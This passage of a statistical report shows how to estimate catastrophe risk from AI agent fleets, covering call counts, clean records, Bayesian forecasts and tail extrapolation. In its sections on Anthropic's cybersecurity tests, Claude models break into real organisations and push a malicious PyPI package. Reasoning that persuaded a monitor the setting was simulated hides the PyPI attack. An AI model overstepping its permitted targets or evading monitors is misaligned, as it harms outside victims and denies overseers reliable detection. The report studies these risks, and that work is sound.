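Google's API accounts for only part of Google's own traffic, let alone the world's. According to Epoch AI, Google's models were processing 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025, or more than 30 trillion a day. That autumn, Google (2025) reported that customers were using 7 billion tokens a minute directly through its API, or about 10 trillion a day. If the two figures count tokens in the same way, about two thirds of the total came from elsewhere, such as Google's own products.

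In 2025, Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily token volume in two ways. It got 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day for GPT-5 from the computing power OpenAI had for running models, and about 20 trillion from ChatGPT's message count. It settled on a median of 19 trillion and called the calculation from computing power speculative. Usage has grown a great deal since then.

The largest published total is China's, which *Today, the token economy is emerging* (Hale, 2026) puts at more than 140 trillion tokens a day in July 2026, three times Google's API traffic in October. Adding the Chinese and Google totals and applying the table's agent shares and tokens per call gives about 300 million to 12 billion agent calls a day. That leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's own products, so a world total in the billions is likely, though hundreds of millions is possible if agents account for little of the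 traffic.

### Checking the estimate against users

User numbers provide a separate check. 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), a Chinese summary of an American report on how Codex developed, gives an October 2026 figure of more than 40 million weekly users for Codex and ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks. To make a billion calls a day, those users would each have to average 175 calls a week, or three and a half of the example fleet's 50-call sessions.

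That looks modest compared with heavy use of similar tools. In an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic reported that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Someone who used an agent that much would need only about nine calls an hour to make 175 a week. But many of the 40 million users are new to agents and may use them for only a few minutes, so 20 hours isn't a good estimate for the typical user.

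N depends on the mean number of actions per user, which can be far above the median because a few people account for most of the agent work. Johnston and colleagues measured how long Codex worked for each OpenAI employee per day, adding together the hours of agents that ran at the same time. The median employee had 2.5 hours of agent work on June 11, 2026, while employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day. Multiplying the number of users by what a typical user does can therefore greatly underestimate N.

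ChatGPT alone gives a rough minimum for the number of actions. Epoch AI projected about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day for September 2025. If 21.9% of them led to at least one tool call, the share in June 2026, that would be about 880 million calls a day. Many of those would be web searches, which seldom do damage, so a fair estimate of N for a catastrophe calculation depends on what the calls do.

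Download counts cannot replace any of this. *How are AI agents used?* tracked tool downloads as they rose from 80,000 to 14 million over about a year, but an agent may call a tool a million times after one download, or never.

### Which calls could do lasting harm

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closest to examining tool calls directly. Its researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API and had Claude, Anthropic's model, classify each one from its context, such as the agent's instructions and the conversation so far. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how much the agent was working without human direction. It also judged whether a person was involved and whether the action could be undone.

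Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or a rule that a person must approve certain actions. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering.

For the example fleet, 0.8% of a billion calls a day is 8 million irreversible calls. That is a better figure to use from here on than the 10 million invented for the previous section. As before, p has to rise when N is narrowed. If these calls carried all the risk, each would have a one-in-8-million chance of causing a catastrophe.

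The sample has almost a million calls, so chance variation in the 0.8% estimate is small, with a range of about 0.78% to 0.82%. Misclassification could matter much more, because irreversible calls are so rare. If Claude wrongly labelled 0.5% of the reversible calls as irreversible, the true share would be about 0.3%. If it missed half of the irreversible calls, the true share would be 1.6%. Across the fleet, that range is 3 million to 16 million calls a day.

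Anthropic lists other limits. The sample covers one provider over a few months from late 2025. Claude judged each call separately because Anthropic cannot reliably link API requests into sessions, so the study cannot detect harm that builds up over several calls. Some of the actions may also have been simulated. Several of the riskiest groups of calls looked like security tests, and Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place. Agents that make many calls in a row also weigh heavily in the sample, which distorts a count of different deployments but is the right weighting for N.

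Reversibility is also only a rough proxy for lasting harm. Most irreversible calls, like the customer email, are trivial, while some reversible ones can do serious damage. An agent that opens a company's network to outsiders for an hour can close it again, but it can't take back anything attackers copied in that hour. So 8 million is a reasonable working figure for the number of dangerous calls, not an upper limit.

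N can't be reliably narrowed to the calls that no person oversees, because Anthropic published the share of irreversible calls and the share without human involvement separately. If 27% of irreversible calls have no human involvement, the same share as for all calls, the fleet makes about 2.2 million such calls a day. But the overlap could be anywhere from none of the 8 million irreversible calls to all of them. Human involvement also fell as tasks became more complex, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. The 73% of calls labeled as having human involvement is an upper bound. When Anthropic's staff checked the labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement but sometimes reported involvement where there was none.

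Leaving reviewed calls out of N can also mean counting the same protection twice. If p comes from a deployment where people review actions, it is already lower because reviewers prevent some catastrophes, so N should include the reviewed calls too.

### What growth does to the total

All these counts are rising quickly. Google's API traffic rose from 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to more than 10 billion in the fourth, and Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) reported more than 16 billion. Rijo gives 22 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and nearly 32 billion for the third. Traffic thus more than quadrupled in a year, doubling about every five and a half months.

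Steady doubling has a striking consequence, which is easiest to see with whole numbers. If an agent makes 1 call in the first period, then 2, 4, 8 and 16, the last period has 16 calls and all the earlier ones together have 15. The same holds for smooth growth. If the fleet makes r calls a day now and its volume doubles every D days, then

calls made so far = r × D / ln 2

and the next D days bring the same number again. If growth began at a definite date rather than stretching back forever, the next period slightly exceeds everything before it. A clean record therefore covers no more actions than the next doubling period will add.

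Suppose the example fleet's volume doubles every six months, a little slower than Google's traffic, and p is one in a trillion per call.

| | Volume stays at 1 billion calls a day | Volume doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| Calls in the next year | 365 billion | 790 billion |
| Expected catastrophes in the year | 0.365 | 0.79 |
| Chance of at least one in the year | 31% | 55% |
| Time until the chance reaches 50% | 693 days | 340 days |
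| Time until the chance reaches 99% | 12.6 years | 2.1 years |

Growth shortens long waits the most. If a fleet is very likely to have a catastrophe within 13 years at constant volume, doubling the volume every six months shortens that period to about two years, leaving much less time for improvements. To keep the expected number of catastrophes per day constant, the operator would have to halve p every six months.

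Tokens and calls can grow at different rates. Longer sessions use more tokens per call. In the worked session, going from 50 to 100 calls raised tokens per call from 34,500 to 59,500, so if Google's customers had made that change over the past year, their calls would have grown about 2.7-fold while tokens grew 4.6-fold. A rising share of agent work would have the opposite effect. Johnston and colleagues offer some evidence of both trends. Weekly Codex users increased more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026, and the share of personal-plan users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6% in about half a year.

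User counts grew faster still, but they are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users in early June, so the 40 million in October would mean a doubling every six or seven weeks. However, the October number includes ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched in July, so some of the increase is probably a change in what OpenAI counts. 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not explained what made a user "active" in the combined count, or how many were ChatGPT users trying the feature for the first time.

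Agent use cannot keep doubling indefinitely, and growth has already slowed for some agents. 虎嗅's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) cites tracking data in which Claude Code grew 5.2% over the four weeks to August 10, while Codex grew 20.8%. At those rates, Claude Code would take about a year to double and Codex about 15 weeks. An operator planning for the next year should use its own recent call volumes and try more than one growth rate.

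The mix of calls can also change. *How are AI agents used?* reports that the share of monthly downloads that went to action tools rose from 24% to 65% over 16 months. The number of servers that let agents make payments rose from 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. If the example fleet's volume doubled while its irreversible share rose from 0.8% to 1.6%, it would make 32 million irreversible calls a day, four times as many as now.

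## Estimating the probability from past records

After counting N, the analyst can estimate p from records of what agents have already done. If a log covers n sessions and x of them caused the event, the simplest estimate of the risk per session is x/n. Its accuracy depends on how well someone searched the log for failures and on whether future sessions will resemble past ones.

### Three incidents in 141,006 test runs

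After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems.

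The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated machine and retrieve hidden information. In one exercise, the invented target company had the same name as a real website. Claude attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. In the third, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

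That makes six runs but only three incidents. The four runs against the same company shared an exercise, a clash of names and an open internet connection, so they are closer to one repeated failure than to four separate ones. If the testers had repeated that exercise ten times as often, they might have recorded 40 such runs without discovering a new kind of failure.

Whether we count incidents or the runs involved in them affects both the estimate and its apparent precision. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of 2.1 per 100,000, with a 95% Poisson interval of 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000. At the lower end of the interval, which corresponds to 0.62 expected incidents, the chance of three or more incidents is 2.5%. At the upper end, which corresponds to 8.77 expected incidents, the chance of three or fewer is 2.5%. Counting all six runs involved in the incidents would double the estimate to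 4.3 per 100,000 and give an interval of 1.6 to 9.3. The top of that interval is only about six times the bottom, compared with 14 times for the incidents, but the extra precision is false because the calculation treats the four linked runs as independent.

Even the interval for three incidents is probably too narrow. The same outside company built all the exercises involved, and a single mistake left them all connected to the internet. If that mistake is counted as one event, the interval widens to between 0.02 and 4 in 100,000.

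### Why the rate doesn't carry over to the example fleet

The example fleet runs 20 million sessions a day. At 2.1 incidents per 100,000 sessions, it would have about 426 incidents a day, with a range of 88 to about 1,240. These figures are not a valid forecast, because the test runs differ from the fleet's sessions in almost every way that affects the risk.

The models' task was to break into a computer, which few of the fleet's users would request. Anthropic ran the models without the monitoring and classifiers (automatic filters against misuse) that accompany its public models, and says these would have blocked the behaviour. The prompts also falsely told Claude that it had no internet access. None of the incidents came close to a catastrophe by the thresholds discussed earlier, so the 426 would be break-ins, not catastrophes.

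The units also differ, because a run is much longer than a session. In a follow-up assessment published in September, Anthropic estimated that each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The run that attacked PyPI contained 1,881 actions, about as many as 38 of the fleet's sessions combined.

The rate is the chance that a dangerous situation arises multiplied by the chance that the model does harm in it. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the PyPI attack, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world, but they suggest that the rate of 2 in 100,000 was low mainly because few runs combined an open connection with a task that Claude couldn't finish inside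 the test, rather than because Claude behaved well in those runs.

To forecast such break-ins, the fleet's operator would need to know how often the same situation arises in its own sessions. Suppose it arose in one session in 10 million, or two sessions a day. If the model then did harm in 30% to 80% of those sessions, as in the simulations, and no safeguard stopped it, the operator would expect an average of 0.6 to 1.6 such incidents a day. That estimate would leave out every other kind of failure, such as an agent deleting a customer's records, because Anthropic's search looked for models that had reached the internet.

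Software engineers have long faced the same difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that the reliability of one operating system differs greatly from site to site. At the time, nobody knew how to use failures measured in one environment to predict how often the same program would fail in another.

### The choice of denominator

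The September assessment also added a fourth incident, from January 2026, found in transcripts that Anthropic's first search had missed. Anthropic doesn't say how many transcripts it missed, but if there were few, the rate rises to about 2.8 in 100,000, well within the original interval.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, the logs of subagents (helpers that an agent starts) and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

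Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about one in 120 million, some 2,500 times lower than the July figure. Claude's behaviour is the same in both calculations, but most of the 481 million transcripts probably came from settings where such a break-in could hardly happen. Applied to the fleet, the new rate would give one incident every six days instead of 426 a day, but it is no more valid than the July rate. An analyst can make p look almost as small as they like by adding harmless sessions to the record, so the record needs the same mix of sessions as the deployment.

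A record of failures also goes out of date when people act on it. Anthropic has since hardened its test environments and monitors them more closely, so the risk of the same tests today is probably lower than the old rate. Engineers use reliability growth models to estimate how much such repairs help. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to a military-style command and control program whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the average time to the next failure became 3.6 times as long, but the total running time became almost 12 times as long. Testers tend to find the common faults first, so later repairs remove rarer faults and improve the program less.

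### The rule of three

For catastrophes, most records contain no failures, so the estimate x/n is zero, which isn't a credible value for the risk. An operation could still be fatal even if a surgeon has done it 20 times without a death.

A clean record can still rule out high values of p. If each of n independent actions fails with probability p, the chance that all of them go well is (1 − p)^n, or very nearly e^(−np). Now find the p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

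e^(−np) = 0.05

np = ln 20 ≈ 3.00

p ≈ 3/n

If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If p were any higher, a record with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence the limit is about 4.6/n, because ln 100 is about 4.6.

The limit is not a guarantee. Among many operators whose agents had a true p of 3/n, one in twenty would have a clean record after n actions, and their logs would look the same as those of operators with far safer agents.

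The rule is common in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting no deaths in their series of keyhole operations, and advised using it when n is above 30. At n = 30 the rule gives 10% and the exact limit is 9.5%, while at n = 4 the rule gives 75% and the exact limit is 53%. None of the four Anthropic incidents was a catastrophe, but that alone can't rule out a 50% chance that the next such incident would be one. An analyst would need other grounds, such as what the models could reach, to argue for a lower figure.

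3/n is an upper limit on the probability, not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods for monitoring drug safety, notes that regulators' guidance uses the rule to assign frequencies to some side effects that never appeared in trials, which can make them look more common than they are. Suppose one patient out of 10,000 in a trial has a rash and none has liver failure. Under the guidance, the rash would get a frequency of 1 in 10,000 and liver failure would get 3 in 10,000.

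The rule also works for subgroups, with n as the size of the subgroup. If the example fleet made a billion calls in a day without a catastrophe, the upper limit on p would be 3 × 10^-9 for the average call. For the 8 million irreversible calls alone, it would be 3.8 × 10^-7 per call. Both limits allow up to 3 expected catastrophes a day, so narrowing N to the irreversible calls doesn't lower that number unless the analyst has separate evidence about them.

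A record with no incidents puts an upper limit on their probability only if we know how many runs it covers. In August 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, announced that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. The announcement doesn't give the number of runs, and the limit would be 3% for a hundred runs but 3 in a million for a million runs.

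### OpenAI's internal agents

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that the system monitoring its internal agents had raised no alerts of the highest severity in tens of millions of sessions. The 95% upper limit on the probability of such an alert is 1.5 × 10^-7 per session if there were 20 million sessions, and 3.3 × 10^-8 if there were 90 million.

The example fleet's assumed risk of 5 × 10^-8 per session falls between these limits. If OpenAI's sessions had carried that risk, the chance of seeing no top-severity event would have been 37% over 20 million sessions and about 1% over 90 million. The record is therefore quite compatible with the assumed risk if the true count is near the bottom of that range, but hardly compatible if it is near the top. This comparison treats top-severity events as catastrophes. If less harmful behaviour can also trigger the highest alert, catastrophes must be rarer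 than the limit allows, provided the monitor would give every catastrophe its highest rating.

That proviso matters because an alert count shows only what the monitor caught. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before reading anything into a result of zero. The correction is easy to derive. If a monitor catches a fraction d of failures, an action leads to an alert with probability d × p. With no alerts in n sessions, the rule of three limits d × p to 3/n, so

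upper limit on p ≈ 3 / (d × n)

The table shows how this changes the expected number of top-severity events in a day when the fleet runs 20 million sessions, assuming those sessions are as risky as OpenAI's.

| Share of failures the monitor catches (d) | Upper limit per day, from 20 million clean sessions | Upper limit per day, from 50 million clean sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 6 | 2.4 |
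| 10% | 30 | 12 |

One way to estimate d is to check whether a search finds incidents that people already know about. Anthropic's wide search found all four of its known incidents. By the exact version of the rule of three, this result rules out only values of d below 47% with 95% confidence. The true number of incidents could therefore be about twice the number found, even if the known incidents were a fair sample of all incidents. They may not have been, since Anthropic knew what they looked like when it designed the search.

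Some of Anthropic's monitors did worse, including one type that reads a model's written reasoning after the event to look for sabotage and recklessness. Anthropic found that this type would have caught two of the three incidents the company studied closely. It would have missed the PyPI attack because Claude's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. This result may not apply to OpenAI's monitors, and two out of three is consistent with any d from 9% to 99%.

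The PyPI case also suggests that d varies between kinds of failure, whereas the formula assumes that the monitor misses failures at random. Claude justified the attack with the same argument that misled the monitor, so the most serious failures may be the ones a monitor is most likely to miss. If d is close to zero for some kind of failure, a clean record of any length puts no useful limit on that failure's probability.

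Gaps in coverage have the same effect. OpenAI said that its system monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and that the rest came mainly from unusual or local setups. At 20 million sessions, about 20,000 would be missing from the record. Leaving them out would hardly matter if they were as risky as the others, but unusual setups may well be riskier.

People outside the company can't be relied on to notice, either. When Anthropic contacted the victims of its models' attacks, neither of the two organisations it reached had detected anything. Before July 2026, an analyst relying on complaints would have found no break-ins in those 141,006 runs and calculated an upper limit of 3/141,006, the same rate that Anthropic then found.

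The agents in OpenAI's record got their work from OpenAI's own staff, whereas a public fleet also takes requests from strangers, some of them hostile. As estimates for the fleet, the Anthropic rate is probably far too high, and the OpenAI limit could be too low.

### Forecasting from a clean record

The rule of three gives an upper limit on p, but an operator usually wants to know how likely the next n actions are to be clean after n clean ones. Bayesian statistics can answer this. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what someone believes about p before seeing the record, and updates it using that record.

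The simplest prior is uniform, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For a given p, the chance of n clean actions is (1 − p)^n, and the average of this over all values of p is 1/(n + 1). The average chance of n + m clean actions is likewise 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m actions are clean, given that the first n were:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

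When m equals n and both are large, this is almost exactly 50%. A fleet that has made a trillion calls without a failure therefore has only an even chance of making the next trillion without one.

Another common choice is the Jeffreys prior, which weights each value of p in proportion to 1/√(p(1 − p)). This puts more weight on very small risks than the uniform prior does. After n clean actions, the chance that the next m are also clean is close to √(n/(n + m)), or about 71% when m = n.

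Both priors are meant to express ignorance, but the chance of at least one failure in the next n actions is 50% with the uniform prior and 29% with the other. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cites this conflict as one reason for putting real information into the prior. It also warns that a cautious upper limit can mislead when an analyst uses it in further calculations. For example, putting p = 3/n into the formula for the chance of at least one catastrophe gives 95% for the next n actions. That figure is correct if p is at its upper limit, but it is not a forecast, because p is probably lower. The uniform prior gives 50% because it averages over all the values that p might have.

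### What Littlewood and Strigini showed about software

Littlewood and Strigini reached the 50% result for software in 1993, while considering requirements such as the one for civil aircraft, which allowed fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. They assumed that failures arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer starts with no view of that rate. Under these assumptions, after any period without failure, there is an even chance that the next period of the same length will also be free of failure. An observer relying on testing alone would therefore need a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years on one machine, to have an even chance of another billion hours without failure.

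Their general formula lets the observer start with a definite belief. If t0 is the period of clean running so far, the chance of a further period t without failure is

((b + t0) / (b + t0 + t))^a

where a and b describe the prior belief. Setting a to 1 and b to 0 gives the uniform result, and setting a to 1/2 and b to 0 gives the 71% of the Jeffreys prior. Smaller values of a represent more optimism about very low failure rates. With a at 0.1 and b at 0, the chance of an equally long clean period is 93%. A clean record can't settle which value of a is right, so the forecast depends heavily on what the observer believed at the start.

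Littlewood and Strigini calculated how strong that belief has to be. In one of their examples, a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, and an observer concludes that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million more. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have given the program a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test began. Anyone who concludes from a short test that a system is extremely reliable must have believed it nearly as strongly beforehand.

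The same thing happens with the example fleet. Suppose an analyst thinks the fleet's p is equally likely to be zero or one in a trillion per call. Even if p is one in a trillion, a year of 365 billion calls has a 69% chance of being clean, so a clean year raises the probability that p is zero only from 50% to 59%.

Littlewood and Strigini found that other kinds of evidence, including careful design, mathematical proofs about the program and the developer's past successes, each add some confidence but not enough to justify a strong belief at the start. If a method has produced n systems and all of them succeeded, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), assuming a uniform prior and independent, comparable projects. By that formula, a company that had released eight models without a catastrophe could be 90% sure that the ninth would also avoid one. Treating the models as comparable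 is generous, because each new one is different from the last.

The result limits what people can know about software's reliability, not how reliable software can be. Littlewood and Strigini say that very reliable products containing complex software exist, but that people learn of their reliability from long use. Some later writers cited their paper as setting a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, such as a failure probability of one in 10,000. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini reject that reading. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence it is practical to collect.

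Littlewood and Strigini also note that faster computers have made very long tests practical. The main doubt then moves from the length of the test to whether the test setup, including the part that decides what counts as a failure, can be trusted. Similarly, the example fleet makes a billion calls a day, so its operator can build up a long record quickly but still depends on a monitor to recognise failures. A deployed fleet also exposes the public to the risk while it collects this evidence, whereas Littlewood and Strigini's tests take only time and money.

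### Clean records in a growing fleet

The forecast gets worse when volume is growing, because a fleet whose call volume doubles steadily makes as many calls in the next doubling period as in its whole past. The uniform prior then gives a 50% chance of no failures over the next doubling period, 25% over the next two and 12.5% over the next three. With the Jeffreys prior, each doubling period multiplies the chance by about 0.71.

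Suppose the example fleet has doubled every six months until now. It has made about 263 billion calls, none of which has caused a catastrophe. The table shows the chance that the fleet will still have caused no catastrophe by later dates, both if growth continues and if volume stays at today's billion calls a day.

| Time from now | Volume keeps doubling: uniform prior | Volume keeps doubling: Jeffreys prior | Volume stays constant: uniform prior | Volume stays constant: Jeffreys prior |
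|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 50% | 71% | 59% | 77% |
| One year | 25% | 50% | 42% | 65% |
| Two years | 6% | 25% | 27% | 51% |

By the rule of three, 263 billion clean calls limit p to about 1.1 × 10^-11, almost 90 times lower than the fleet's assumed one in a billion. At today's volume, that limit allows at most one catastrophe about every 88 days on average. If volume doubles, the operator needs twice as many clean calls to have the same assurance about a day's risk.

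These figures assume that p stays the same. Operators replace their models often, and a new model may have a different p, so the old model's calls are weaker evidence about it. Growth limits the loss of evidence, since half of all the calls so far took place in the last doubling period. If the fleet switched models six months ago and its operator counts only the calls since then, the record shrinks to about 132 billion calls and the limit on p doubles. The next six months would then bring twice as many calls as the new model has made, and the chance of no catastrophe during them would be 33% with the uniform prior and 58% with the Jeffreys prior.

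## Estimating the probability from tests on rare behaviour

If an operator tests 1,000 sessions and sees no failure, the rule of three excludes only risks above about 3 in 1,000 per session. By counting failures alone, the operator would need 60 million clean test sessions to exclude risks above the example fleet's assumed 5 × 10^-8 per session. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from each test. Most of these methods rely on the fact that a model that gave a safe answer also had some chance of giving a harmful one. Testers can often estimate that chance without seeing the harmful answer.

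### The chance that a query draws out a behaviour

A language model usually picks each token at random, with some tokens much more likely than others, so the same query can lead to different answers. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces a particular behaviour its elicitation probability. If one query has an elicitation probability of one in 1,000 and another has one in a billion, a single trial of each would almost certainly not show the behaviour, even though the first query is a million times more likely to produce it.

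Jones and colleagues measured this probability in three ways. The first multiplies the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of one specific harmful sentence. It needs the least compute, a single pass through the model, and works even when the result is far too small to observe by sampling, but it ignores every other wording of the same instructions. The second uses only the probability of one key word, such as the name of an ingredient, given the words before it. The third and most realistic way is to sample many answers and count how many contain the key word. It also needs the most compute, and 100 answers are too few to measure a probability below 1%.

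With an elicitation probability for each query, one can define three measures of the risk from n queries at deployment:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of the n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each query once.

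The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure from the earlier sections, with a separate p for each query.

### Extrapolating from the ten worst queries

All three measures depend on queries that are too rare to appear in a small test. Jones and colleagues estimate them with what they call the Gumbel-tail method, which works as follows:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries.
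2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Keep the ten highest scores. The highest stands for the top 1/m of all queries, the next for the top 2/m, and so on.
4. Plot the logarithm of these shares against the scores and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n and read off the score there.
6. Convert that score back into a probability, which is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

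The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. If that type is the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of values above a level falls in a straight line once the level is high enough. Jones and colleagues expected the Gumbel type partly by analogy with training, where a model's error falls predictably as developers add computing power. They tested this assumption on data but did not prove it. The double logarithm in the score keeps every forecast below 100%, however far the line extends.

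### A worked extrapolation

Suppose the example fleet's operator tests 1,000 sessions and estimates each one's chance of ending in a catastrophe. The highest estimate is 10^-6 and the tenth highest is 10^-8. These numbers are invented, and nobody can yet measure such probabilities for whole agent sessions.

The tenth highest score marks the top 1% of sessions, so it is the forecast for the worst of 100 sessions. The highest score is the forecast for the worst of 1,000. When the scores lie on a straight line, every tenfold increase in sessions multiplies the exponent by the same factor. Here that factor is 0.75, because the exponent falls from 8 to 6. The exponent is therefore 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 at 10,000 sessions, 3.4 at 100,000, 2.5 at a million and 1.9 at 10 million. At the fleet's 20 million daily sessions it is 1.74, so the worst session of the day has about a 1.8% chance of catastrophe.

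Averaging over the whole extrapolated curve gives a risk of 3.0 × 10^-8 per session. Across the fleet's 20 million daily sessions, that means an expected 0.6 catastrophes a day and a 45% chance of at least one. The average over the 1,000 tested sessions is 1.7 × 10^-9, about 18 times lower, because nearly all the risk lies in sessions rarer than one in 1,000. An operator who used the test average instead would put the daily chance at 3%.

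The forecast is very sensitive to the few worst queries in the test. In the table, the tenth-highest probability stays at 10^-8 while the highest varies by a factor of about three in each direction.

| Highest probability in the test | Worst session in a day | Average risk per session | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 × 10^-7 | 0.2% | 4.6 × 10^-9 | 9% |
| 10^-6 | 1.8% | 3.0 × 10^-8 | 45% |
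| 3.2 × 10^-6 | 8% | 1.6 × 10^-7 | 96% |

Jones and colleagues fit the line to all ten scores, which reduces the effect of a single odd value. But they list sensitivity to the particular test set among the method's main weaknesses.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous information. For each of 10 chemical and 9 biological topics, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 queries meant to draw out harmful instructions. They used small samples of these queries as test sets, forecast the risk for larger samples and compared the forecasts with the measured values. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst query in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training, all from 2024.

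For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal model, which assumes that the scores of all queries follow a bell curve. Its fit depends mostly on ordinary queries, whereas the Gumbel-tail method uses only the worst ten. The table gives each method's average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
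| Worst-query risk, dangerous information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, dangerous information | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous information, 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The Gumbel-tail forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts of 90,000 queries from 900. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. If the 72% and the average error describe the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of 3,000.

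The direction of the errors matters for safety because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal model. An unbiased method would do so half the time, so the Gumbel-tail method tends to overestimate. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 cut the Gumbel-tail method's average error by about 0.7 powers of ten, while the log-normal model hardly improved.

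The misaligned choices in the table come from an experiment closer to agents' work. Jones and colleagues wrote roughly 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was, under each prompt, to choose the worse of two actions in multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasting errors were small, but the researchers point out that a model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does with real tools.

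They also tried the realistic measurement, sampling up to 500 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The average error for the worst query was only 0.17 powers of ten. When the worst query's probability was below 50% in the test set but above 50% at deployment, the method predicted the crossing 75% of the time. These probabilities were much larger than those of exact sentences, which leaves less room for error.

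### Beyond the range that anyone has checked

Jones and colleagues simulated deployments at most about a thousand times larger than their test sets. Estimating the risk for the example fleet from 1,000 test sessions means extrapolating 20,000-fold to cover one day of sessions and seven-million-fold to cover a year. An operator who tested 1,000 calls and wanted to cover the trillion calls that the fleet makes in under three years would be extrapolating a billion-fold.

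Jones and colleagues argue that the method should carry over, because billions of queries require only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. A thousand-fold extrapolation covers three powers of ten and a billion-fold one covers nine, so the line has to stay straight for three times as far. Their results give some support for the method at larger scales, since with 1,000 test queries, the average error in the aggregate risk rose only from 1.14 to 1.36 powers of ten as the deployment grew from 10,000 to 500,000 queries. But nobody has checked whether the error keeps rising so slowly, and in another of their experiments the forecasts overestimated more as the extrapolation grew longer.

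The bigger danger is that the rarest queries differ in kind from those in the test. Suppose one in 100,000 of the fleet's sessions involves an unusual setup, such as an agent controlling a water plant, and each of these sessions has a 1% chance of catastrophe. If the fleet ran 200 such sessions a day, it would cause two catastrophes a day on average. A test of 1,000 sessions would have only about a 1% chance of including even one such session, and a line fitted to the other sessions' scores would not reveal the risk.

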